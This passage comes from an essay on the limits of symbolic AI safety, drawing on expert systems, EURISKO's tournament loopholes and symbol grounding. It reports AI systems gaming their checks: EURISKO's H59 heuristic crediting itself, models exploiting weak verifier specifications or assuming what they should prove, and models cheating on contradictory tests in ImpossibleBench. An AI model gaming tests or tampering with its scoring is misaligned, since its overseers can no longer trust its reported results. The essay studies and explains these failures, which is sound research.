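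This drop resembles the one in Cyc's long arguments. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, will be right four times in a row about 89% of the time. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text. That would be a problem for a hospital robot that recognized fire exits by camera.

A language model can give a sensible answer to almost any everyday question, but nobody can list the premises it used, so a hospital using one would have to rely on its test record. Cyc can list its premises, but it often lacks the ones it needs. Lenat and Marcus suggested combining them, using each to check the other's conclusions and language models to translate English sentences into Cyc's language.

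In an early attempt at translation, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was given a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. Its translation looked right at first, but it had the date touching the object. Today's models make far fewer such mistakes, but one would still be dangerous in a knowledge base because it would become a premise.

Models could probably help most with coverage. If the hospital's engineers asked one what might stop a robot from moving, its answer would very likely include spilt liquids and things caught in the wheels, among dozens of other causes. The engineers could then check each suggestion and write a rule for it. If they asked several models and the last few added nothing new, that would be some evidence that the list was nearly complete, but only weak evidence, because the models were trained on much of the same text and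 are likely to omit the same causes.

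## How did expert systems fail outside the cases they were built for?

A longer list of hazards makes surprises rarer, but the hospital's robot will still meet some. How much harm they do depends partly on whether the program can detect that a case is unfamiliar. Expert systems, which researchers and companies built from specialists' rules from the 1970s onwards, provide a long record of how programs handle unfamiliar cases. Some did as well as the specialists on the kind of case their builders had in mind.

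### From a laboratory result to a prescription

MYCIN, a program from Stanford University, advised doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and later for meningitis. It had about 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, gives an example that comes down to this:

- IF nobody is certain what the organism is,
- and it is Gram-negative (the result of a laboratory stain),
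- and it is rod-shaped,
- and it is aerobic (it grows in oxygen),
- THEN there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.

The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1 that an expert chose to express the strength of the inference. Suppose the laboratory is certain about the stain (1.0), fairly sure about the shape (0.8) and less sure about oxygen (0.6). MYCIN takes the lowest value, 0.6, as its certainty that all the conditions hold. It multiplies this by the rule's 0.8 and concludes with a certainty of 0.48 that the organism belongs to the family. Certainty factors aren't probabilities, so a certainty of 0.48 doesn't mean that such conclusions are right 48% of the time.

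MYCIN works backwards from its goal. To recommend a treatment, it first has to establish whether any organism needs treating. Under one rule, an organism needs treating if it causes significant disease. Under another, an organism is probably significant if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile. No rule determines where the sample came from, so MYCIN prompts the doctor for this information. If the doctor doesn't know, MYCIN ignores any rule that depends on the answer.

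Ignoring a rule can be dangerous if the rule is meant to exclude something. One of MYCIN's rules excludes five antibiotics for patients with meningitis. If the program can't establish that a patient has meningitis, the rule has no effect and the five drugs stay on the list.

### Ten patients with meningitis

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) compared the program with doctors in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN prescribed treatment from the same written summaries as five infectious-disease specialists from Stanford's faculty, a more junior specialist, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated these prescriptions and the treatment the patients had received. They didn't know who had prescribed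 what, or that one of the prescribers was a program.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases in which most raters accepted the treatment | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists, on average | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment the patients received | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
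| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN's lead over the best Stanford specialist was only two ratings out of 80, so it is fairer to say it matched the specialists than beat them. Yu and colleagues attribute its success partly to thoroughness. Doctors may not think of rare diseases, whereas MYCIN always checks for those in its rules. Human prescribers missed a treatable infection seven times, and five of those cases involved tuberculosis.

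The raters also disagreed with one another. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN had, and the other four rated treatment with penicillin alone unacceptable. To prove that MYCIN's treatments were acceptable, engineers would first have had to decide whose judgment to use as the standard.

All ten patients had infectious meningitis, so the test could not show how MYCIN would handle a patient with something else. The program never went into routine use. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987), an article in the New England Journal of Medicine, reported that few programs, if any, had an active role in advising doctors.

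### A prescription for cholera

McCarthy's *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) called expert systems "brittle" because they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually don't recognize their own limitations. If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die long before the two weeks were up. *Common Sense Knowledge*, another part of the same lecture, explains that the patient loses a fatal amount of fluid while the antibiotic is working. McCarthy knew of no system at the time that could represent two processes happening at once.

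MYCIN had symbols for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but none for illness or death. It didn't predict what a treatment would do to the patient, so a doctor couldn't ask what might go wrong with penicillin. It also never compared patients. If two members of a family had the same symptoms and one died after the recommended treatment, nobody could tell MYCIN about the death before asking how to treat the other.

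These gaps limit what anyone could have proved about MYCIN. The obvious safety requirement is that it never recommends a treatment that lets a patient die of something preventable, but its language could not express this. Engineers could have written a substitute, such as "never recommend an antibiotic alone for cholera", but someone would first have had to anticipate the cholera case.

MYCIN did better with bacteria that were completely new to it. Scientists understood the cause of Legionnaires' disease only after the program was finished, so a doctor who typed in the name of the bacterium would have got the reply "unrecognized response". This was unhelpful but safe, because the doctor would have known to look elsewhere. Cholera was a more dangerous case because the bacterium's name was in MYCIN's vocabulary and some rules applied to it. Shortliffe had already acknowledged the risk, calling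 it a "dubious assumption" that the 65 quantities MYCIN used to describe a case included everything clinically relevant.

McCarthy accepted that a doctor would presumably know to treat a cholera patient's diarrhoea too, and he thought MYCIN did reasonably well as long as its users had common sense and understood its limits. That is a good defence of MYCIN as an adviser, but it wouldn't apply to a program that gave the drugs itself.

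### Choosing the cases by their answers

The University of Pittsburgh's INTERNIST-1 covered a much wider subject, all of internal medicine. After 15 person-years of work, it contained profiles of over 500 diseases. Each profile listed the findings that can occur with a disease, how strongly each finding suggests the disease, and how often patients with the disease have that finding. The program gave a disease points for the findings it explained, and subtracted points for expected findings that were absent and for findings the disease didn't explain. It accepted the leading disease if it was at least 90 points ahead of any other disease that could account for the same findings.

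INTERNIST-1 considers only a disease's lead over the other candidates, so it can choose one with a low score. If the patient's real disease has no profile, the program may accept a poor match because the other candidates are even worse.

Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, tested the program on difficult cases that Massachusetts General Hospital had published in 1969. Of 42 cases, they kept the 19 in which every major diagnosis had a profile. They expected about that share because they estimated that the knowledge base contained at most 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. A patient with three major diagnoses would then have a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of being fully covered.

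| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital's doctors | Experts who discussed the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses (out of 43) | 25 | 28 | 35 |
| Diagnoses of diseases the patient didn't have | 11 | 13 | 13 |

Leaving out the other 23 cases was a fair way to test the program's reasoning. But the researchers identified those cases from the final diagnoses, which a hospital doesn't have when a patient arrives. A hospital therefore couldn't have limited INTERNIST-1 to the patients it was built for, those with diseases in its knowledge base, without diagnosing them first.

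The program also made mistakes in the cases it covered. Its most frequent mistake, made six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. One patient had low potassium and a brain disorder that results from liver disease. Low potassium can help bring on this disorder, but the program's profile of the disorder didn't separate causes from effects. INTERNIST-1 therefore treated the disorder as the explanation for the low potassium and stopped looking for another. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program wasn't reliable enough for clinical use.

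In *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994) later tested four commercial programs: Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, a descendant of INTERNIST-1. They used 105 difficult cases of real patients, which ten expert clinicians had summarized for the study. The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52% to 71%. On average, the programs suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses that the experts considered reasonable, and most of their suggestions were irrelevant. However, each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts hadn't thought of but agreed were relevant. A doctor could use such a list as a reminder, but it would be a poor basis for automatic treatment.

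### Rules that go out of date

Some expert systems became hard to maintain only after years of success. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to turn customers' requirements into complete specifications for its computers. By 1986, according to the lecture notes *Configuration with R1/XCon*, it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving the company an estimated $25 million a year. Soloway and colleagues (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, also judged its performance satisfactory. But it had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years. About half of the rules changed every year, and changing them was becoming harder.

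XCON's makers changed about 3,100 rules a year, or a dozen every working day. Any proof about the rules would soon have been out of date and needed constant repeating. A computer can repeat a proof easily, but people also have to check that each new rule describes the new products correctly.

GARVAN-ES1, which had a much smaller subject, interpreted thyroid tests at the Garvan Institute in Sydney from 1984, producing about 6,000 reports a year. It grew to about 650 rules for 60 diagnoses and became difficult to maintain. Compton and Jansen blame the way experts explain themselves. In their view, experts give a justification that depends on the situation and never report how they reached a decision.

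For example, a pathologist who sees a report of "normal" might object that the patient's TSH, a hormone that stimulates the thyroid, is high, so the thyroid must be underactive. This is a good reason to reject "normal" for that patient, but if an engineer enters it as a rule for everyone, it will also be wrongly applied to patients who already take thyroid hormone and need a larger dose. The engineer then has to restrict the rule, and the restriction may affect other rules.

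A rule can also stop working even if nobody has changed it. *Analysis of Clinical Decision Support System Malfunctions* (2016), by Adam Wright and colleagues, describes four malfunctions of different kinds at Brigham and Women's Hospital. One alert reminded doctors to test the thyroids of patients who take the heart drug amiodarone, which can damage the gland. It stopped appearing after somebody changed the drug's internal code in another computer system. An alert about screening children for lead stopped after an accidental edit. Of the chief medical information officers who answered the researchers' survey, 93% had seen at least one malfunction, and two-thirds saw one at least once a year.

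The amiodarone alert is a worrying example for safety rules in general, because when a warning fails to appear, people see exactly what they would see if there were no danger. They may notice when a rule that recommends something fails, because the recommendation is missing or odd.

### Which failures could a checker have found?

These failures have four causes, and programs that check rules before a system runs would help with some of them more than others.

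| Cause | Example | Could a checker have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rules | MYCIN had no rule about replacing a cholera patient's fluids | No, because nothing in the rules mentioned fluid loss |
| Interacting rules | A new thyroid rule changes reports that were correct before | Often, if the two rules give different results for the same patient, but an expert has to decide which is right |
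| A changed environment | Another system gives amiodarone a new code | Not from the rules alone, but comparing their codes with the current drug list would have revealed it |
| No means of recognizing an unfamiliar case | INTERNIST-1 accepts the best match among the diseases it has | No, although a reader of the program could see that it accepts a disease however low its score |

The hospital's engineers could therefore prevent many failures by running a checker after every edit and comparing the robot's map and door codes with the building's records every night. Such a comparison would probably have kept the amiodarone alert working, but it only catches changes that somebody records.

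Compton, Preston and colleagues report in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* that asking experts to fill every gap a checker finds isn't very useful in practice. The vast majority of possible combinations of data may never occur, and experts tend to speculate when they have to answer for one they have never seen. A table without gaps may therefore contain guesses, which the program would apply in the same way as its other rules.

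### Corrections that stay local

Compton and his colleagues responded to GARVAN-ES1's problems with a method called ripple-down rules, which keeps each correction in its context. Suppose the first rule says that high TSH means an underactive thyroid, and the program stores the patient whose case prompted it. Later it applies the rule to a woman who already takes thyroid hormone, and a pathologist objects:

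1. The program lists the differences between this woman and the stored patient.
2. The pathologist chooses the one that matters, that she takes thyroid hormone, and enters the right conclusion, that her dose may be too low.
3. The program attaches this as an exception to the first rule and stores her case with it.

From then on, the program checks the exception only for patients who satisfy the first rule, so the correction can't change the reports of patients with normal TSH. It could still be wrong for other patients with high TSH whom the first rule used to handle correctly, because the program compares the new case only with the stored one. Compton and colleagues suggest comparing the new case with every past case, which would protect the old results but not future ones.

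When researchers rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 in this way, they needed about 550 simpler rules instead of 650, and could add ten rules an hour instead of two a day. Pathologists later built a larger system, PEIRS, without help from engineers, while it was in routine use. PEIRS went out of use when its hospital installed a new information system that couldn't send it cases. Its rules had not failed, but it depended on software that its builders didn't control.

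Other written systems have lasted much longer. Mass General Brigham has had DXplain, one of the programs in the 1994 comparison, since 1984. Becker's Hospital Review's *Traditional AI better at diagnosis* describes a study that gave 36 cases to DXplain and two language models. With laboratory results, DXplain listed the correct diagnosis in 72% of the cases, ChatGPT in 64% and Gemini in 58%. Without them, the figures were 56%, 42% and 39%. DXplain's lead over ChatGPT with laboratory results was only three cases, and language models have improved since. TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* reports that newer ones gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had full information, but usually failed to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses. Still, DXplain's record shows that a written knowledge base can stay useful for decades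 if people maintain it and doctors judge its suggestions.

### Can a program enforce its own scope?

A program doesn't need a rule for every case if it can reliably refuse the ones it has no rule for. Researchers had proposed using Cyc's common sense to fix brittleness, but Compton and colleagues tried a much simpler method. For each path through its rules, their program records the values it has seen in earlier cases. If a new case follows the same path but has a value outside that record, the program still gives its conclusion but warns that an expert should check it.

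A test on 21,822 thyroid cases used an expert system that warned of possible errors. The system started without any rules and learned from its mistakes. A second program played the expert and corrected an error only if the system had given a warning. The system misinterpreted 2.8% of the cases and gave a warning for 86% of these errors, which left errors without a warning in 0.4% of all cases. It also gave unnecessary warnings in about 15% of cases.

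At these rates, a laboratory that interprets 100 reports a day would check 17 or 18 of them and miss an error every two or three days. This is a good result for a system that began with nothing, and a finished system should do better. In an earlier trial with a human expert, the warnings caught every error, but about 40% of cases had unnecessary warnings.

The program checks each value separately, so it can miss errors that depend on a combination of values. In nearly all of the missed thyroid cases that Compton and colleagues examined, several results were slightly abnormal. Each was within the recorded range, but together they called for a different conclusion. In noughts and crosses, where a square matters only in relation to the others, the program missed 28% of the errors. It could check pairs or triples of values instead, but would then give more false alarms. Compton and colleagues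 say the method can't guarantee to detect every error. It also can't detect anything that the data leave out, such as spilt glue when a robot has no sensor for it.

A program can best enforce a scope that it can test before it gives an answer. XCON's makers could make it reject any order containing a part that wasn't in the current catalogue, and could prove that it always did so. The hospital could similarly prove that its robot refuses deliveries to wards that aren't on its map. But a diagnostic program can't test beforehand whether a patient's disease is in its knowledge base, because the disease is what the program is meant to identify.

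## Do programs exploit rules that people wrote by hand?

MYCIN's missing rule about fluids could do harm only if a cholera patient turned up, because the program never searched for ways around its rules. Other programs search through many possible plans or designs for one that scores well, and if a gap in the rules allows a high score, the search may well end there. Specification gaming doesn't require a neural network, although most recent examples involve one. EURISKO, the program Lenat wrote before Cyc, didn't contain one, and in 1981 it won a national tournament with the help of loopholes in a printed rulebook.

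### A fleet of 96 ships

The tournament was for a war game called Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships and the fleets then fought. The rules filled three books, about 200 pages in total. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, explains that a ship had about 50 features, such as armour, engines and weapons, with about ten options for each. That allows roughly 10⁵⁰ different ships, and a fleet could contain up to 100 ships. The game's designers had concluded from their own computer model that the best fleet was about 20 giant ships, and most players brought something similar.

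Lenat had never played the game. He wrote 146 concepts to describe it, such as "energy gun" and "crew damage", and gave EURISKO a conventional fleet to start from. The program then repeated four steps:

1. It changed the fleet, for example by adding ships or armour, and discarded any design that broke the rules.
2. It simulated a battle between two fleets.
3. It compared the winner with the loser and wrote new heuristics, or rules of thumb, that would have favoured the winner.
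4. It used these heuristics to choose the next changes.

*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that Eurisko simulated some 10,000 battles. Lenat looked through the results each morning, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked.

EURISKO's final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons instead of one huge gun. In a typical tournament battle, the opponent had 20 ships. The first exchange of fire destroyed 15 of EURISKO's ships and 5 of the opponent's. After four exchanges, EURISKO had 46 ships left and the opponent had one.

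Some of this was good strategy, but parts of the design worked only because of oddities in the rules. When a ship took a crew hit, its crew fell to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100 and a crew of 82 to 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board. The first hit left 100, which was still enough, whereas a crew of exactly 99 would have fallen to 10.

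The fleet also included a tiny, unarmed ship that was too agile for normal weapons to hit. EURISKO found this design when the only survivor of a losing fleet was a lifeboat that the winners couldn't destroy. The rules allowed damaged ships to withdraw for repairs, so a losing player could leave the tiny ship in front, repair all the others and effectively restart the battle as often as necessary. In the final, Lenat pointed this out to his opponent, who did a few calculations and surrendered.

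Lenat credited himself with 60% of the win and EURISKO with 40%, though he wrote that the program had come up with all the innovative designs. A contributor to the online discussion *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* suspects that even 40% is too generous and that EURISKO mainly saved Lenat some tedious simulation. It is reasonable to doubt how clever the program was, but this matters less here because the loopholes were in the rulebook whoever found them, and another entrant came second with a similar but less extreme fleet.

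### New rules and a second win

The organizers changed the rules for 1982. *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982), a draft by Doug Housman, who ran some of the tournaments, makes fifteen proposals. They include abolishing repairs, letting a roll of 12 always hit the smallest ships, and removing an advantage that players gained by fitting a single battery of weapons they never meant to fire. None of the proposals changes the rule for crew hits.

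The draft also shows how a new rule can create a loophole. Housman wanted to let attacking ships slip between two enemy ships, where only those two could fire back. A reviewer objected that a player could then hide a huge warship between two tiny fighters.

EURISKO won again in 1982 with an almost opposite fleet, in which most ships were very fast and had no armour. Lenat told Johnson that the final rules came out only about a week before the event, but the program could reuse general heuristics from the year before, such as making any design choice almost, but not quite, extreme. The organizers then told him they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, so he stayed away.

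EURISKO had found interactions between the rules that nobody had foreseen, but Lenat didn't think it had discovered much about real naval design. He thought its lack of common sense had helped, because human designers started from what works in real life and didn't explore much of what the rules allowed. In a later interview, which the game designer Raph Koster quotes in *How David Beats Goliath*, Lenat called any finite set of rules "a very incomplete approximation of reality".

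### A heuristic that raised its own score

EURISKO could also modify its own heuristics. Each had a score for its worth, up to 1,000, which rose when the heuristic led to useful discoveries. One heuristic, H59, soon reached 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't see why it was so valuable. He eventually worked out that all H59 did was add its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a promising conjecture.

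Lenat found this kind of fault hard to prevent, because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he might add. He finally set aside a small part of the code that the rest of the program could not modify.

The crew of 101 and H59's high score both count as specification gaming, but they need different repairs. Suppose the hospital scores its robot each night from a log, with a point for each delivery and a penalty each time the robot spends more than ten seconds beside a fire exit. A robot that leaves door 7 after nine seconds and comes straight back exploits a loophole, which the engineers can close by writing a better rule. If the robot's software can edit the log, it could also avoid the penalty by deleting the entries about door 7. Rewording the rule wouldn't prevent that, so the engineers have to make sure the software can't write to the log.

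Formal proof is much better suited to protecting the log. "This program never changes that file" is an exact statement, and engineers can prove it without deciding what counts as blocking a door. They also need that guarantee for any other proof to last, because a theorem about a set of rules no longer applies once the program can rewrite them. EURISKO's rewriting could go badly wrong. Under one of its heuristics, all machine-written heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. Luckily, that heuristic was one of the first the program deleted.

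### Plans that depend on a mistake

A planner searches in a similar way through a hand-written model of what each action does. Suppose the hospital's model contains 100 routes to ward 3, and the engineers forgot a flight of steps on one of them, which makes that route look the fastest. Someone who chose a route at random would run into the mistake 1% of the time, but a planner looking for the fastest route chooses it every time. If the engineers had instead entered steps that don't exist, the planner would avoid that route. A search therefore tends to pick out the mistakes that make a plan look better than it is.

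*Goal-constrained Planning Domain Model Verification of Safety Properties* (2018) says that errors in a planning model can lead to plans that fail in the real world. It proposes searching the model for plans that reach the goal but violate a safety property, and proves that the search finds one exactly when the model allows one. The search would reveal a route through an operating theatre, but not the forgotten steps, because it uses the same model that omits them.

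The warning is general and isn't based on a named accident. The usual result may be no worse than a robot stuck at the foot of some steps, because a plan based on a false model typically fails when the robot tries to carry it out. EURISKO's loopholes worked because the tournament used the same rules that the program had searched. A mistake in the specification is more like the tournament, since the robot really can do what the specification allows, such as coming and going every nine seconds.

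Tax law is another set of written rules with exploitable loopholes. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a prototype that generates possible tax plans from a description of the rules and explains them to the user. The paper's example is the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", which combined two loopholes with several international agreements. Companies used it from about 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax.

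*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025) gave language models the legal background and goals of known tax strategies and asked them to fill in a missing step or invent a whole strategy. OpenAI's o1-preview came up with what appears to be an entirely new strategy that works, although no model did this consistently. These models are old, so their unreliability is weak evidence of what current ones could do. A court can reject a scheme that follows the letter of tax law but defeats its purpose, a protection that formal rules lack.

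### Programs that pass the proof checker

A program verifier seems harder to exploit than a test or a judge, because it accepts only programs that meet their specification for every possible input. Several research groups have therefore trained language models by rewarding them when a verifier accepts their code.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a small model to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A program scored 1 if it passed verification, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 if it changed the specification's conditions or switched off the verifier. On 265 tasks not used in training, the model's average score rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

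A closer look at five of these tasks showed that the score was misleading. One task described a packing problem, but its specification required only a non-negative answer, so the model's program always returned zero. Another task's specification contained a function that calculated the right answer, and the program just called it. The verifier correctly accepted both programs because they met their specifications.

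The study then had another language model rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in a larger collection for difficulty, for how faithfully the specification matched the task, and for how much of the solution it gave away. Only 1,149 tasks passed this filter. When the small model trained on these, its average score on new tasks peaked at 0.247 and later fell to 0.097. Loopholes can't account for the whole difference, because the filter also removed easy tasks. AI had also drafted many of the specifications, and a careful engineer might have written better ones.

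Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, deal with two more direct ways to cheat. A model can weaken the specification until it is easy to prove, or it can tell the verifier to assume whatever the proof was supposed to show. They added an audit that overrules the verifier, and chose the scores so that neither method pays:

| What the model does | Score |
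|---|---|
| Proves its program meets the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honestly proves part of it | 0 to 1 |
| Proves an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Never submits anything | −1.5 |
| Assumes what it should prove | −2 or less |

Like Lenat's protected code, the audit keeps the scoring out of the model's reach. It seems to work well. After training, the share of programs that passed both the verifier and the audit rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on one set of test tasks and from 56.3% to 100% on another.

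But the audit only compares the submitted specification with the original, so it would accept the packing program that always answers zero. The tasks behind the 100% figure come from real software projects, and each specification describes a simplified model of the project's code. When Ma and colleagues also required a repair to the code itself, 72.5% of the repairs passed the project's own tests. This shows that many repairs can fail despite a perfect score from the verifier, though it isn't evidence of cheating.

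Loopholes are even easier to create when the model also writes the specification. *SpecRL* (2026) explains that an empty specification, which any program satisfies, can get a higher reward than a serious attempt that fails to verify, so a model in training may learn to write empty ones. *SpecRL* gives empty specifications a score of zero, which removes the most obvious cases but not specifications that are only slightly too weak.

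### Does a stronger search find more loopholes?

These cases suggest that whether a system games its rules depends on how extensively it searches and how incomplete the rules are, not on whether it contains a neural network. If one design in 1,000 exploits a loophole, a program that tries ten designs at random has about a 1% chance of finding one. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 designs and to over 99.99% with 10,000, the number of battles EURISKO simulated. Real searches aren't random, but a search guided by the score should find high-scoring loopholes sooner than a random one would.

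It also doesn't seem to matter much whether people wrote the rules or a program learned them. Ma and colleagues point out that a model can pass a set of tests and still be wrong on inputs that the tests omit. If a learned judge replaces the tests, training drifts towards incorrect answers that the judge scores highly. The packing program exploited a formal specification in the same way.

Studies of learning systems mostly fit this argument. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues in which more capable systems exploited a faulty reward more, sometimes with a sudden jump. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave language models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so models could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more often, and OpenAI's GPT-5, the most capable model in the study, cheated on 54% of the tasks in one set.

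Anthropic's models were an exception, as Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and less capable Sonnet 3.7. A more capable model is better at finding loopholes, but its training also affects whether it uses them. Language models learn a lot from text about what people usually want, so developers can train them to act on that knowledge.

A planner that works only from written rules has no such knowledge, so it has no basis for rejecting a plan that satisfies every rule, however absurd the plan would look to a person. A symbolic system could therefore be more prone to gaming than a well-trained language model with an equally powerful search and equally incomplete rules. Written goals prevent goal misgeneralization, but specification gaming has a different cause, and this is a serious problem for the idea that written knowledge would remove it.

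Engineers can also limit the search. MYCIN missed things, but it didn't exploit its rules, because it applied them to one patient at a time and never searched thousands of treatments for the highest score. Similarly, the hospital could have its robot choose from ten routes that a fire officer has walked. That would be very safe, but it would give up a planner's main advantage, which is finding good plans that nobody had thought of.

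### Does patching ever finish?

The best defence of written rules is that people can read them and fix a loophole, though only after someone has noticed it. One sentence would have closed the crew loophole, whereas a neural network might need retraining.

People often can't find a flaw in the rules just by reading them. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) used GPT-4 to write planning models and let users check them in plain English. The method did not rely on users finding every error at that stage, because people may not think of a constraint until they see a plan that violates it. A strong search therefore helps the defenders too. The hospital's engineers could run their most powerful planner in a simulation, read its strangest plans and correct the rules before any robot moves.

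*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. People review every new statement, and more than a third of the collection consists of tests and simple facts that help check whether the definitions behave as intended. AI provers regularly try to prove or disprove the statements. When people inspect the results, they mostly find faulty statements rather than new mathematics.

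Contributors have corrected 291 faulty statements so far. In about half, the formal version misstated the source, for example by leaving out a condition. In *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*, Alexeev and Mixon (2025) found a typical error in the formal statement of a conjecture about arithmetic modulo v, in which numbers start again from zero when they reach v. The statement accidentally allowed v to be 0.

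After all this checking, an audit of 100 statements from one release still found at least 14 that didn't match their sources. Seven were slightly different problems that were no easier, four were impossible to prove, and only three were too weak. People tend to notice when a specification is too strong, because nobody can prove that the system meets it, but one that is too weak allows a valid proof that people may then rely on. Three weak statements in a hundred is a good result for a benchmark, but it would not be for a hospital's safety rules.

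Patching can finish quickly, though, when everyone can agree on what a statement should mean. The mathematician Paul Erdős had left one of his problems vaguely worded, and an AI system solved one reading of it in January 2026. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that by the next day participants in an online forum had identified the version they thought was intended, and AI soon solved that one too. *h1* (2026) reports proofs of two conjectures after similar corrections to their formal statements. *OEIS Open* (2026) adds that conjectures about whole numbers are relatively unlikely to contain such errors, because they don't depend on long chains of definitions.

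Engineers can estimate how many loopholes remain unfound by comparing two independent searches. Suppose one search finds 20 loopholes and the other finds 25, with 10 on both lists. The second search found half of those on the first list, so its 25 are probably about half of the total, which would be 50. Together the searches have found 35, so about 15 remain. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to miss the same loopholes, as two similar language models probably would.

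The estimate also assumes that the rules stay the same while people search. When the tournament's organizers changed the rules, EURISKO found loopholes in the new version. Patching can also stall, because someone has to agree to close a loophole and the people who profit from it may object. The Double Irish was notorious, yet it lasted for about two decades.

For the fire-exit rule, the engineers could close the nine-second loophole by allowing a robot only ten seconds beside an exit in any hour. A simulation might then show two robots parked side by side just over a metre from door 7, obeying the new rule but still blocking the way to the door. The engineers could add that a path two metres wide must stay clear from the corridor to the door. After a few more rounds they might well find no more loopholes, because the building doesn't change much and a fire officer can quickly tell whether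 people could get out. If the rule were instead that the robot must never be a nuisance to patients, they would have no such test, and people could disagree about whether each new plan was a loophole.

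## Do the symbols mean what their names say?

A fire officer can judge a rule about exits partly because the officer can recognize a fire exit. The robot's inference engine has only the symbol FireExit, and every proof about door 7 so far relies on the assumption that something attaches this symbol to the right doors. A symbol's grounding is its link to the things people intend it to stand for.

Drew McDermott warned in 1976 that AI researchers were taking for granted that symbols mean what their names say. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" may mislead many people, especially himself, by assuming what he ought to show. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believes that it implements some part of understanding (quoted in levon003, 2023, *wishful mnemonics*).

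If the engineers renamed FireExit in the same way, their theorem would show only that the robot never stands for more than ten seconds within one metre of a door labelled G0034. Nobody at the hospital would rely on the theorem without asking how doors get that label.

The psychologist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), compares a purely symbolic program to someone who has to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. The dictionary defines each word with other Chinese words, so the learner can't find out from it what any of them refers to. Someone who already speaks another language might just manage by drawing on that language and on experience of the world, as codebreakers sometimes do. Harnad thinks nobody could learn a first language this way, and a program that has only symbols is like a first-language learner. By this argument, Cyc's tens of millions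 of assertions relate its symbols to one another but don't connect them to the things they name.

The usual reply is that symbols get their meaning when someone connects the system to the world in the right way. Harnad objects that this understates the problem, because most of the difficulty is in picking out the right objects. He proposes that a program learn detectors for the features that distinguish, say, horses from mules and donkeys, and he considers neural networks a natural candidate for learning them. The detectors would ground elementary symbols, which people or programs could then use to define others.

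Harnad wanted to explain how minds work, which is a harder task than the hospital's. The robot only needs the right label on the right doors, and it doesn't have to understand what a fire is. A radio tag screwed to each exit would be enough, as long as nobody removes one.

### A valid proof beside a blocked exit

Suppose the hospital uses a camera instead of tags. Door 12 is a fire exit, but a linen trolley hides its sign, and the camera's software misses it. The engine treats any door without the label as an ordinary door, and reasons as follows:

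1. Door 7 is the only door labelled FireExit.
2. The robot is half a metre from door 12 and 20 metres from door 7.
3. No door labelled FireExit is within one metre.
4. The robot may therefore wait here.

The robot parks across door 12 for an hour, even though it has a valid proof that it isn't blocking a fire exit. The risk of this is considerable even with a good detector. If the hospital has 40 fire exits and the detector recognizes each with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%.

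Brian Cantwell Smith begins *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) with a much more dangerous error of this type. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat doubted the report because the system was new, tensions weren't particularly high, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon, which the system's designers hadn't predicted.

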